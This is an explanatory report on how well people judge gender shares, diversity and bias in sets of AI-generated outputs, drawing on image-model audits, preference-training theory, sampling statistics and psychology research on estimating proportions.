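# How Reliably People Judge Shares, Diversity and Bias in Sets of AI Outputs

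## What a set of outputs shows that one output cannot

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt. The process is partly random, so the same prompt usually gives a different result each time. A single result can show a false date or a hand with six fingers, but it takes many results to show how often the model depicts a doctor as a woman, or how much its short stories differ from one another. Developers and auditors often study these broader properties by showing people several results together and asking whether the set looks varied or fair. How far to trust the answers depends as much on human perception and memory as on the model.

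Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, generated 100 images from the prompt "doctor" with SDXL, an image model of the Stable Diffusion family. Six showed women. None of the 100 images for "engineer" did. The bias is in how often men appear across each set, not in any single image. A picture of a male doctor is a good answer to the prompt, and a model that drew women and men equally often would still draw a man half the time. Li and colleagues point out that a single output can also be biased by itself, such as a written reply to "what is the gender of doctors?"

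Newer models have the same problem. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, and 76.4% showed men. The share was 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for the later SD 3 Medium. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six image models, and every nurse they generated in hospital scenes was a woman.

Combining outputs from different models or prompts can hide the differences between them. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial models prompts with no demographic content, such as "a person" and "someone", and collected 1,600 images from each. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time, and GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. Women make up 61.5% of the combined images, a mild tilt that describes neither model. Results also varied with wording within GPT Image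 1.5, which drew 99.2% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone". This report therefore uses "output set" to mean several outputs from one model for one prompt.

### Why ratings of single responses miss shares

Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce responses with high predicted reward. Raters typically see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Image services gather similar data from their customers. Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for each prompt and learns from the one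 the customer selects, so the feedback is about a single picture even though the customer sees the whole set.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability of preference:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that such data contain only the probability, for each pair of responses, that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Raters can't use these comparisons to record how often they think each kind of response should appear.

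*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a picture of "a software engineer". A rater has no reason to prefer one picture of a woman to one of a man, but may well prefer a mixed set to a set of men. Similarly, when someone has asked for a random digit, a rater has no reason to prefer a 3 to a 5, but may well prefer an even spread of digits to a run of sevens.

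What does training do with a rater's indifference? The adjustment step normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a strength that engineers write as β. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best model under that penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model produces response y, and R(y) is the reward. Suppose for simplicity that the reward for a picture of a doctor depends only on the doctor's gender. Then training multiplies the odds that the doctor is a woman by a fixed factor, *e* raised to the reward difference divided by β. This adds a constant to the log-odds, the logarithm of a share divided by one minus that share. If raters prefer neither gender, the constant is zero, and a model that starts with 6% women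 still produces 6% after training.

A slight preference among raters, however, can change a model's shares a great deal. If a model starts with even shares, β is 0.1 (an illustrative value), and raters choose the man in 55% of mixed pairs, the optimum is a model that draws men 88% of the time, a share nobody asked for. To bring a model that draws women 6% of the time up to even shares at the same β, raters would have to choose the woman in about 57% of mixed pairs. That percentage depends on the starting share and β, neither of which the rater knows.

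So single-response ratings affect shares only as a by-product. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that standard preference training often cuts the diversity of a model's outputs significantly, and the exponential in the formula helps explain why. Human comparisons are now one of several stages of training, and Lambert notes that AI models supply many of the judgments. An AI judge that scores one response at a time also misses what only a set of outputs can show.

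### Share, target distribution and balance

Describing a set exactly requires first naming an attribute, which is the feature used to compare the outputs, such as gender, colour or genre. A share is the fraction of the set in one category of that attribute. In the doctor images, the share of women is 0.06.

A share can be judged good or bad only against a target distribution, the shares that the set ought to have according to some stated standard. Balance is how close the actual shares are to the target. Li and colleagues measure imbalance with a "fairness discrepancy", the straight-line distance between the two lists of shares. If the target for doctors is half women and half men, each actual share is 0.44 away from its target, so the discrepancy is √(0.44² + 0.44²), or about 0.62. A set that matches the target scores 0, and the all-male engineers score 0.71, the worst possible result with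 two categories and an even target.

The choice of target can change the result. Gupta and Brown scored their images against two targets, an even split and the actual US workforce. The images of scientists missed both, since women are 48% of the workforce in that category and between 1% and 18% of the images. For surgeons, women are 22% of the workforce, so a model that matched it exactly would still be 28 percentage points away from an even split. The choice also affects which model looks better. The oldest model, SD 1.5, and the newest, SD 3 Medium, were almost equally far from an even split, at 28.9 and 29.1 points on average. Measured against the workforce, SD 1.5 underrepresented women by an average of 27.1 points and SD 3 Medium by 20.4.

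Even comparing outputs with "the real world" requires choosing which group to count. The official category behind the 48% includes physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. Li and colleagues raise a harder case, the prompt "the president of the United States", where more data would not settle the disagreement. Some people would want the pictures to include women on principle, while others would call such pictures false because no woman had held the office.

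### Diversity, and three ways to measure it

Diversity is how many different kinds of output a set contains and how evenly they are spread, for a stated attribute. The attribute must be stated because a set can be diverse in some respects and uniform in others. Li and colleagues, for example, describe a set of images of white male doctors with varied hairstyles, lighting and camera angles. The method in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) is based on naming the attribute before anyone judges the set.

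Suppose a model draws eight pictures for the prompt "a dog", and we want to measure how much the breed varies. Four pictures show Labradors, and the other four show a poodle, a beagle, a boxer and a collie. The simplest measure is the number of distinct breeds, which is five.

The Simpson index, in the form used here, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The Labradors have a share of 1/2 and each of the other four breeds has a share of 1/8, so the squares are 1/4 and four times 1/64. They add up to 0.3125, and the index is 0.6875. This is the chance that two pictures drawn at random show different breeds, if the first is put back before the second is drawn.

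Entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how hard it is to guess the breed of a picture drawn at random. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. The Labradors contribute 1/2 × 1 and the other breeds 1/8 × 3 each, for a total of 2 bits. A set with two dogs of each of four breeds also has an entropy of 2 bits, so the two sets are equally diverse by this measure. The set with five breeds is less diverse by the Simpson index and more diverse by the number of kinds.

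| Eight pictures of dogs | Distinct kinds | Simpson index | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of one breed, 1 each of four others | 5 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 2 each of four breeds | 4 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 5 of one breed, 1 each of three others | 4 | 0.56 | 1.55 |
| 4 of one breed, 3 of another, 1 of a third | 3 | 0.59 | 1.41 |

In the two lower rows, entropy is higher for the set of four breeds but the Simpson index is higher for the set of three, because the two formulas give different weight to rare breeds. A breed with one picture in eight adds only 1/64 to the sum of squares, so the Simpson index depends mostly on the common breeds. Entropy gives single pictures more weight, and a plain count gives a breed with one picture as much weight as a breed with five. None of these is the correct measure, so a rater who is asked only how "diverse" a set is has to settle on some trade-off between the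 number of breeds and how evenly the pictures are spread among them, and two careful raters may settle on different ones.

Diversity also differs from balance, because none of the three formulas contains a target. A set of eight pictures of nurses showing seven women and one man has a Simpson index of 0.22, and so does a set showing seven men and one woman. Women are 87% of registered nurses in the figures that Gupta and Brown use, so the mostly female set is almost perfectly balanced against the workforce, while the mostly male set is far from balanced. Greater balance and greater diversity amount to much the same thing only when the target is equal shares.

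### Four meanings of "reliable"

When people call human ratings reliable, they may mean that the ratings are accurate, meaning close to a known truth about the set or the model. They may instead mean that different raters agree, that one rater is consistent and gives the same answer to the same set a week later, or that raters can tell two sets apart when the sets really differ.

A rater can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a rater who overestimates every share by ten points is never accurate but still ranks the sets correctly. A rater who calls every set "fairly diverse" is perfectly consistent, but those ratings can't be used to compare models.

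Agreement is the easiest measure to mistake for accuracy, because researchers can compute it without knowing the truth. Albuquerque and colleagues found an example when they tested their method on reference sets, whose composition they knew in advance. One set held eight pictures of chairs, labelled as eight different kinds, but every rater counted only three or four. The raters were close to unanimous, yet according to the label they had missed at least half of the kinds. On inspection the chairs looked much alike, apparently because the prompts had named materials such as metal, iron and aluminium. The raters were arguably right about what the pictures showed, while the label correctly described what the researchers had requested. Researchers who report accuracy therefore always need to state which truth they mean.

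The same researchers report high agreement in their main study, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give). They were right to test accuracy separately, on the reference sets, because an illusion that all raters share raises alpha even though it makes their judgments wrong.

### From sample to rating

Judging a set takes several steps, and each can introduce error. The first is drawing a sample from the model. A rater can judge eight pictures correctly and still be wrong about the model that made them, which is why Balestri drew 400 images per prompt from each model.

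A rater notices some outputs in a set more than others. If the outputs are stories or long answers, the rater reads them one after another and has to remember the early ones.

Next the rater sorts the items into categories. The raters who judged the chairs made their mistake at this step, since they could see every chair but put iron and aluminium ones in the same category. Sometimes no category fits. Li and colleagues, for example, had to discard many pictures of astronauts because the helmets hid the faces. Software can do the sorting instead, but it also makes errors. Gupta and Brown used a face classifier, checked 50 of its labels by hand and found 48 correct.

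From the sorted items the rater estimates a share, or forms an impression of diversity. Some raters count and others go by feel.

The rater then judges the set by comparing the estimate with a target that they may never have put into words. Two people can both estimate that a fifth of the surgeons are women, and one will call the set fair because it resembles the profession while the other calls it biased because it is far from half. The wording of the question can make it even less clear what raters are judging. Li and colleagues, for example, asked which set was more "diverse and fair", which combines two properties in one answer.

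Last, someone uses the rating as a figure in an audit or a signal in training. Averaging many raters' judgments partly cancels their random errors but not the errors they share, which training can build into the model.

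## How much a small sample can reveal

Chance alone can move the shares in a small set a long way from the model's own. Take a model that draws men and women equally often, and suppose that each picture is independent of the others. The number of men in a set of n pictures then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ men}) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here p is the model's share of men, and the first factor counts the orders in which k men can appear among n pictures. With eight pictures and even shares, there are 256 equally likely sequences of men and women. Only 70 of them, or 27%, contain four men and four women, matching the model's true even split. Six men and two women account for 28 sequences, seven men and one woman for 8, and eight men for 1. Doubling that total to include the sets that tilt toward women gives 74 sequences, or 29%. So an even model produces a 6–2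 split or a more uneven one slightly more often than a 4–4 split. An auditor who checked such a model with eight pictures for each of 20 occupations, the number Gupta and Brown used, would find splits at least as uneven as 6–2 in about six occupations by chance alone.

Comparing two models is also hard. Suppose one draws men 50% of the time and the other 70%. A rater who knows the skew is toward men sees eight pictures from each, counts the men without error and picks the set with more. Adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts shows that the rater picks the more skewed model 72% of the time, finds a tie 14% of the time and picks the wrong model 14% of the time. If the rater doesn't know the direction and picks the set further from an even split, the rater is right 54% of the time, ties 25% and is wrong 21%, because the even model's chance tilts toward women now also look like skew.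 Even a rater who knows the direction would need about 36 pictures from each model to be right 95% of the time. Asking more people about the same sixteen pictures wouldn't help, since perfect counters would all give the same answer.

Small sets are worst at revealing rare outputs. If a model produces something 1% of the time, the chance that it appears at least once in a set of twenty is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A rater who assumes the model's share matches the set's share will be wrong whether or not it appears, because it will make up either 0% or at least 5% of the set. A rater would need 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

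For the same reason, the absence of something from a small set is weak evidence. A model that draws women 31% of the time still produces only men in about 5% of sets of eight. Li and colleagues generated 100 pictures of engineers and got no women, which is much more informative. By the same 5% standard, that model draws women less than about 3% of the time.

### How many outputs an estimate needs

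Statisticians usually describe the precision of an estimated share by a margin of error. For reasonably large samples, the share in the sample falls within this distance of the model's share 95% of the time:

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when p is one half, so a sample size calculated with that value is large enough for any p. An estimate within 10 percentage points then requires about 96 outputs, and one within 5 points requires about 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs. For eight outputs the formula gives a margin of about 35 points, though it is only a rough guide for so small a sample. Balestri's 400 images per prompt give a margin of just under 5 points.

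Few raters would look through 385 pictures. But if twelve raters each count a different set of eight, their combined counts cover 96 pictures, which is enough for the 10-point margin.

### Why small sets understate diversity

The share in a small set is too high about as much as it is too low, so its errors cancel out over many sets. Errors in diversity don't. The two random draws behind the Simpson index have a 1/n chance of picking the same picture twice from a set of n, and a picture can't differ from itself. Otherwise the two pictures are separate outputs of the model, which differ with a probability equal to the model's own index, D. The average index in a sample is therefore

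$$E[\hat{D}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) D$$

The Simpson index of a set of eight outputs is on average an eighth lower than the model's, and the index of a set of two is on average half the model's. Multiplying a set's index by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of outputs in the set, removes this bias. The set with four Labradors and four other dogs had an index of 0.69, so the corrected estimate for the model is 0.79. The bias doesn't favour either model when two models are compared using sets of the same size, but it makes a set of twenty look more diverse, on average, than a set of four from the same model.

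Entropy has a similar bias. A model that shows men and women equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, but sets of eight outputs from it average 0.90 bits. The number of distinct kinds can mislead more seriously. One model might draw Labradors 81% of the time and 19 other breeds 1% of the time each. A set of eight of its pictures shows 2.5 breeds on average. If a second model draws only five breeds, equally often, a set of eight shows 4.2 on average. The first model draws four times as many breeds as the second, but its sets will usually look less diverse.

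| Outputs in the sample | Margin for a share near 50% | Chance of seeing an output with a 1% rate | Average Simpson index, relative to the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 points | 8% | 87.5% |
| 20 | ±22 points | 18% | 95% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 63% | 99% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 98% | 99.75% |

### What people expect of small samples

Even people who could be expected to know statistics can overestimate what a small sample will show. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked 84 people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result. The respondents then estimated the chance that another 10 subjects would give a significant result by themselves. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is 48%, and only nine people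 answered between 40% and 60%.

The law of large numbers is the theorem that very large samples closely match the population they come from. In "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers," Tversky and Kahneman argue that people expect the same of small samples. In one of their examples, which is close to a rater's situation, a psychologist studies which of two toys infants prefer, and four of the first five choose the same toy. Many psychologists would feel some confidence that the preference was real, but if infants had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur three times in eight.

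People who expect samples to resemble one another also look for causes when the samples differ. In another question, a student had found a strong effect in 40 animals and a weaker one, in the same direction, in 20 more. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, but 30 of 77 respondents advised the student to look for an explanation. A developer who sees a 4–4 set from one version of a model and a 6–2 set from the next may do the same. Hong and Feldman have planned a replication of the 1971 study. PCI RR, a service that reviews research plans before the data exist, accepted the plan in principle in 2023.

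Research on coin flips points to the same expectation. In *The perception of randomness* (1991), Bar-Hillel and Wagenaar reviewed experiments in which people either judged whether a series looked like the work of a coin or tried to produce one themselves. In both tasks people expected too much alternation between heads and tails. They expect a random series to be balanced and irregular even over short stretches, so streaks in truly random series look nonrandom to them. *Why Are People Bad At Randomness* reports that people often judge random sequences to be systematically biased toward heads or toward tails. When a model produces two kinds of picture equally often, 29% of sets of eight split 6–2 or more unevenly. A rater auditing the model who expects every set to split about evenly would wrongly judge it biased in many of those cases.

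The size of the effect depends on the question. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accurate answers about coin flips that a computer had already generated. On average, participants gave a first flip a 44–50% chance of heads, but only 32–37% after nine heads in a row. The effect also appeared when the flips had no order. When participants learned that five flips picked at random from a set of a thousand or a million were all heads, they gave another random flip a 40% chance of heads. Pictures in a grid have no order either, so this result is closer to a rater's task than the streak result is. Fewer than half of the participants showed the gambler's fallacy, though it was far more common than the opposite error.

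The same participants were fairly accurate about how many heads to expect in ten flips, once Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for how the question divided the answers. In the first experiment, participants gave exactly five heads a 20% chance when they rated all eleven possible counts, but a 39% chance when the only alternative was "anything else". The true figure is 24.6%. Earlier studies that used a single set of answer categories may therefore have measured the effect of the categories as much as people's beliefs. With a thousand flips, however, participants overestimated the chance of results far from even. They gave 487 heads or fewer a 26% chance, when the true figure is 21.5%. If people think about models in the same way, they will underestimate how much a large audit can reveal.

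Some psychologists doubt that the classic results show a faulty idea of chance. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that someone who remembers only short stretches of coin flips will find runs rarer than their average frequency suggests. Four heads in a row are as common on average as three heads followed by a tail, but runs can overlap, so they clump together. Five heads in a row, for example, contain two runs of four. As a result, only about 47% of series of 20 flips contain four heads in a row, while about 75% contain three heads followed by a tail. When 12 students watched a machine produce a random series and then typed random series of their own, they typed too few runs, but the rates at which each pattern appeared at least once closely followed those of a random process (a correlation of 0.97).

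In a second experiment, with 72 people, Warren and colleagues found that experience reduced the bias. They estimated that participants had about a 76% chance of ending a run of three before watching 600 random flips and about a 62% chance afterwards, compared with 50% for a fair coin. This is good evidence that people can learn what randomness looks like. A rater would still be wrong to take a 6–2 split as proof of bias, because the probability of that split doesn't depend on memory.

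Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, offer another way to reconcile the evidence. They conclude that people understand that a larger sample gives a better estimate, but not how widely repeated small samples scatter. In one well-known problem, people read about two hospitals, with about 15 and 45 births a day, and say which recorded more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the binomial formula gives about 55 such days for it and about 25 for the larger one. Across 29 studies that asked about many repeated samples in this way, a median of 33% of people answered correctly, the same as guessing among three options. In six studies that asked about a single sample from each source, the median was 76%.

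Their explanation fits most of the studies they collected, although six is a small number and one further experiment found no difference between the two kinds of question. It also suggests that raters would probably know that forty pictures are a better guide to a model than eight, but would have trouble deciding whether a 6–2 split means anything. They would need to know how often an even model produces such a split, and people answer this kind of question no better than chance.

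Expertise helps somewhat. When *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* put the hospital problem to 44 scientists, 41% got it right, compared with 20% of the undergraduates who first answered it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, people with doctorates who were told the sample size rated their confidence in findings from large samples at about 70 on average, and in findings from small ones at about 43. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, trained 100 people by showing them samples of different sizes. The trainees became better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, but only 38% reported learning to wait for larger samples before answering.

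### Accurate about the sample, naive about its source

Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger (2002), in *On the misperception of variability*, proposed that people don't correct for the bias in small-sample diversity, and that this is why the world looks more regular to them than it is. Konovalova and Le Mens (2018), in *Learning Variability from Experience*, describe two of the 2002 paper's experiments. In the first, participants saw 28 paper cylinders coloured to different heights, then two more groups of 28, and were asked which was more like the original. One group was identical to the original and the other was slightly more or slightly less varied. People chose the wrong group more often when it was less varied, as if they remembered the original as more uniform than it was. In the second experiment, people saw all 28 items of one population but only seven of another. The two populations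 were equally varied, but most people judged the one they had sampled to be less varied.

Konovalova and Le Mens ran a similar test with 303 people online. Participants saw numbers on balls drawn from two bags, five from one and 50 from the other, without knowing that both bags had the same mix of numbers. When a bonus depended on picking the more varied bag, 61% chose the one with the larger sample. When asked which bag had more "variety", 70% chose that one. Answers to a third question, about which bag would give two numbers closer together, were indistinguishable from chance. The word "variety" may partly explain the 70% figure. Fifty balls show more different numbers than five, so some people may have been describing the balls they saw rather than judging the bags.

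Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Konovalova and Le Mens also analysed a survey in which Dutch adults estimated how ten characteristics, such as income and stress, were distributed across the country. The respondents' own social circles were less varied than the population in 92% of cases, but their estimates for the country understated the variation in only 61%. For education, most respondents overestimated it. People evidently know things about their country that they didn't learn from their friends, whereas a rater who sees eight outputs from an unfamiliar model has much less other knowledge to draw on.

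*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) argues that such errors generally arise because people describe their sample accurately but assume the population has the same properties. This assumption has little effect on estimates of a share, because the share in a random sample is right on average, but it leads people to underestimate spread and range, because a small sample is on average narrower than the population.

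In an earlier paper, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, the same researchers (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) tested the idea with questions about the populations of countries. They asked 20 students to give ranges that they were 50%, 75% or 100% sure contained the true figure. Another 20 students judged how likely each of those ranges was to be right. If people answer by recalling four similar countries, the middle half of those four makes a natural 50% range, but it is usually too narrow and often off-centre, so on average it covers only 34% of the true values. The fraction of recalled countries that fall inside a range someone else supplied has no such bias. As the account predicts, the students who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them. The judges were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points,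 though the model predicted almost no overconfidence for them.

If this result also holds for AI outputs, a rater's answer to "how likely is it that this model draws women 40–60% of the time?" would be more trustworthy than a range the rater came up with. This is a guess, because the students were recalling facts, not looking at a set of outputs.

The claim that people describe samples accurately is also questionable. Ota and Maloney (2024), in *Dissecting Bayes*, showed people 5 or 30 dots and asked for the probability that a new dot from the same source would fall between two lines. The answers were systematically wrong, but the errors would make little difference in most decisions. A separate test of how much each dot affected people's choices found that a model based on a single extreme dot explained the choices better than a model that used the whole sample correctly. People also misjudge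 shares that are in plain view, which is a separate source of error.

### From the set to the model

If a rater counts seven men and one woman in a set, women make up an eighth of that set, but the model's overall share of women could be quite different. An exact 95% interval for that share runs from 0.3% to 53%. A model that produces men and women equally often would give a split of 7–1 or more uneven, in either direction, 7% of the time, and eight people of the same gender 0.8% of the time.

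Eight pictures can be enough to distinguish a model that hardly ever draws women from one that draws men and women equally often, but they can't establish a moderate tilt towards men. A model that draws women 6% of the time, as SDXL did for doctors, produces a set of eight men 61% of the time, while an even model does so 0.4% of the time. Seeing eight men therefore favours the skewed model by a factor of about 156. Seeing six men and two women favours a model that draws 70% men over an even one by a factor of only 2.7. A rater who thought those two models equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of the 70% model at 73%.

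For diversity, the number of kinds in the set is the minimum number the model can produce. A rater who sees five breeds of dog knows the model can draw at least five, but can't tell from the set which others it draws.

These inferences also require a random sample. If a developer picks the best eight of fifty pictures, a rater can still describe those eight correctly, but the proportions in that set may reflect the developer's taste as much as what the model tends to produce.

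## Estimating the share of a category in view

A rater with enough time can find the exact share of women among eight pictures of doctors by counting, provided each picture is easy to classify. When there are a hundred pictures, or the grid stays on the screen for only half a second, almost everyone estimates instead. Most people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Psychologists have found this pattern with dots, letters, faces and the populations of countries, but they disagree about its cause, especially when the small share belongs to a minority group.

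### The log-odds model

Zhang and Maloney described the pattern in 2012 with a short equation, which Ota and Maloney later applied to the answers in their dot experiment. If p is the true share and p̂ is the estimate, then

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \gamma \,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\gamma)\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The fixed point, p₀, is a share that people estimate correctly. The slope, γ, sets how closely estimates follow the true share. If the slope is 1, every estimate is right, and if it is 0, people give the same answer whatever they see. If it is between 0 and 1, each estimate falls between the true share and the fixed point, which psychologists call rescaling. A slope above 1 pushes estimates away from the fixed point, so small shares look even smaller.

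Suppose γ is 0.6 and the fixed point is 50%. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so the second term disappears. If women make up 10% of a set, the odds are 1 to 9 and their natural logarithm is −2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.32, which converts back to an estimate of 21%. A true share of 90% has log-odds of +2.20 and gives an estimate of 79%.

| True share | Estimate if the fixed point is 50% | Estimate if the fixed point is 25% |
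|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 21% | 15% |
| 25% | 34% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 75% | 66% | 55% |
| 90% | 79% | 71% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% |

The last column could describe a rater who sorts stories into four genres and expects each to be about equally common. This rater estimates a genre with a 10% share at 15% and the remaining 90% at 71%, which adds up to 86% rather than 100%. Researchers can therefore easily test whether the fixed point is at one half by asking some raters for the share of women and others for the share of men, then checking whether the two estimates add up to 100%.

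As long as the slope is positive, rescaling keeps two sets in the same order but changes how far apart they seem. With a slope of 0.6 and a fixed point of 50%, true shares of 45% and 55% become 47% and 53%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. Shares of 1% and 5% become 6% and 15%, so a gap of four points grows to nine. A rater with these values would estimate the share of women among the SDXL doctors at about 16% when it is actually 6%, and so would see the bias but think it much milder than it is.

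The formula gives no estimate for a set with no women, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. But the estimate approaches zero as the true share does, and a rater can see that the set has no women. One woman among a hundred pictures then raises the estimate from 0% to 6%. A later theory, in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, keeps the log-odds scale but limits its range. The limit matters most for extremely small or large shares, which can't occur in a set of eight.

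*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) combines two ideas to explain this pattern. First, people think about a share in terms of odds, for instance comparing the number of women with the number of men rather than with the total. Second, people who are unsure of what they saw rely more on what they expected. For example, someone who sees three very tall trees of an unknown species should guess that the species is tall, but not quite as tall as those three, since most trees are shorter and the three may be unusual.

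A little algebra turns these ideas into the equation. Suppose a glance gives the rater a noisy impression of the log-odds, and that the noise has variance σ². Suppose also that the shares the rater is used to have log-odds scattered around those of p₀, with variance τ². If both follow a normal distribution, the best guess is a weighted average of the impression and the expectation, and the weight on the impression is

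$$\gamma = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

A slope of 0.6 means that the variance of the noise is two-thirds that of the expectations. A rater who counts correctly has no noise, so the slope is 1 and there should be no rescaling.

On this account, rescaling is a sensible habit because it reduces the average error of people who see shares of many sizes. It suits auditors less well because they are looking for heavily skewed sets, and rescaling makes those sets look closer to normal.

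### Dots, letters and circles

Landy and colleagues trace the laboratory evidence back to the 1960s. In 1964 Erlick asked people what proportion of the letters in a string were "a", and in 1990 Varey, Mellers and Birnbaum asked what proportion of the dots on a screen were white or black. In both studies people overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones. People make similar mistakes when they read bar graphs and pie charts.

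Tokita and Hirota (2021) ran a larger and more recent test, reported in *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*. They recruited 300 Japanese adults aged 20 to 39 online and showed them displays of 202 or 302 dots, some blue and some yellow. Participants estimated the percentage of blue dots, which ranged from about 5% to 95%. They had no time limit but were told to answer from a quick impression and not to count.

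After excluding careless answers, misunderstandings and outliers, the researchers fitted a straight line to the estimates of each of the remaining 238 people. The slope was below 1 for 186 people with the smaller displays and 190 with the larger ones, or about four in five. They used plain percentages, so this slope isn't γ, but a value below 1 points to the same pattern. Guessing may explain some of it. Someone who answers at random can overestimate a true share of 5% by 60 points, but can't underestimate it by more than 5.

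The average estimate was off by 7.9 percentage points, which is about the average sampling error when an auditor estimates the share from around 25 outputs of an evenly split model. Generating hundreds of outputs and then having someone judge the share at a glance would waste much of the larger sample's precision.

The twenty displays in Tokita and Hirota's proportion task are also too few to rank individual raters with confidence. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people perform across displays, was 0.58, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. People who were accurate on some displays were not dependably accurate on others. People who did better on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking made smaller errors, but the correlations were moderate (−0.33 and −0.38).

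The same people also judged which of two displays contained more dots. They were right 92% of the time when one display had about 85% as many dots as the other, and 77% of the time when it had about 90% as many. People who did better at this comparison were only slightly better at estimating percentages (the correlation between correct choices and estimation errors was −0.20). Both tests were unreliable, which weakens any correlation between them, and the usual correction strengthens it to about −0.4. Even then, a rater who can tell which set has more women may be poor at estimating the percentage of women in each.

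People differ in both the direction and the size of their errors. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion of Relative Frequency* (2021), 22 people watched a sequence of displays that could stop without warning, then reported the relative frequency in the last one. They were paying attention, since only 0.7% of answers in ordinary trials were wrong by more than 40 points. Most overestimated small shares, but a few underestimated them. One correction for everybody would make those few people's estimates worse, which is a reason to test each rater on reference sets.

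Estimates also depend on what the rater has just seen. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* (2018) describes how these judgments adapt from one trial to the next. A rater might give the same set a different estimate after ten all-male sets than after ten mixed ones, so an auditor should vary the order of the sets from rater to rater.

The size of the pictures can also affect judgments. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When more is not more*, showed students two pairs of circles, each with a white circle above a grey one, and asked which pair had the larger proportion between the circles' areas. In the first experiment, with 36 students, doubling the area of both circles in one pair influenced judgments even though the proportion stayed the same. Shrinking a pair in the second experiment also influenced them. Enlarging the circles fivefold did not increase the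 effect in proportion. Comparing pairs of circles is very different from judging a grid of portraits, but anyone who asks raters to compare two sets can easily show both at the same size.

### Judging a crowd of faces

Faces are closer to what raters of image models see. Ueda (2022), in *Understanding Mood of the Crowd with Facial Expressions*, showed 18 students twelve photographs of different people at once for half a second. The faces were a mix of happy and neutral in one session, and angry and neutral in the other. Each student reported which expression was more common 560 times, with one, three, five, six, seven, nine or eleven emotional faces among the twelve.

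The students had almost no bias toward either answer. They called happy faces the majority half the time when 52% of the faces were happy, and angry faces the majority half the time when 48% were angry. But their judgments were imprecise. About 76% of the faces, or roughly nine out of twelve, had to be happy before the students called happy faces the majority three times in four. Ueda's fitted curve implies that with eight happy faces and four neutral ones, they would be right only about two-thirds of the time. Ueda calculates that in an earlier study by Yang and colleagues, which mixed angry and happy faces, 87% of the faces had to be angry to reach the same three-in-four threshold.

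Showing the faces for longer gave similar results, but their position made more difference. In one experiment, students were evenly split between the two answers at 29% happy faces when those faces were close together, and at 54% when they were spread out. Ueda concludes that people rely on a few faces near the centre of the crowd, and that people with better visual working memory judge the majority more precisely. Placing a model's outputs in the grid at random, and differently for each rater, would keep the same pictures from always being in the centre and counting for too much in the group's overall judgment.

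Alt and colleagues report better performance. In three studies summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they found that people pick up the ratio of men to women in a group within half a second. Gender may be easier to recognise than a mild expression. The tasks also differ, because people's impressions can track the ratio across many groups and still be too noisy for them to judge reliably whether men are the majority in one group. Ueda's students, too, answered "happy" more often as the number of happy faces rose.

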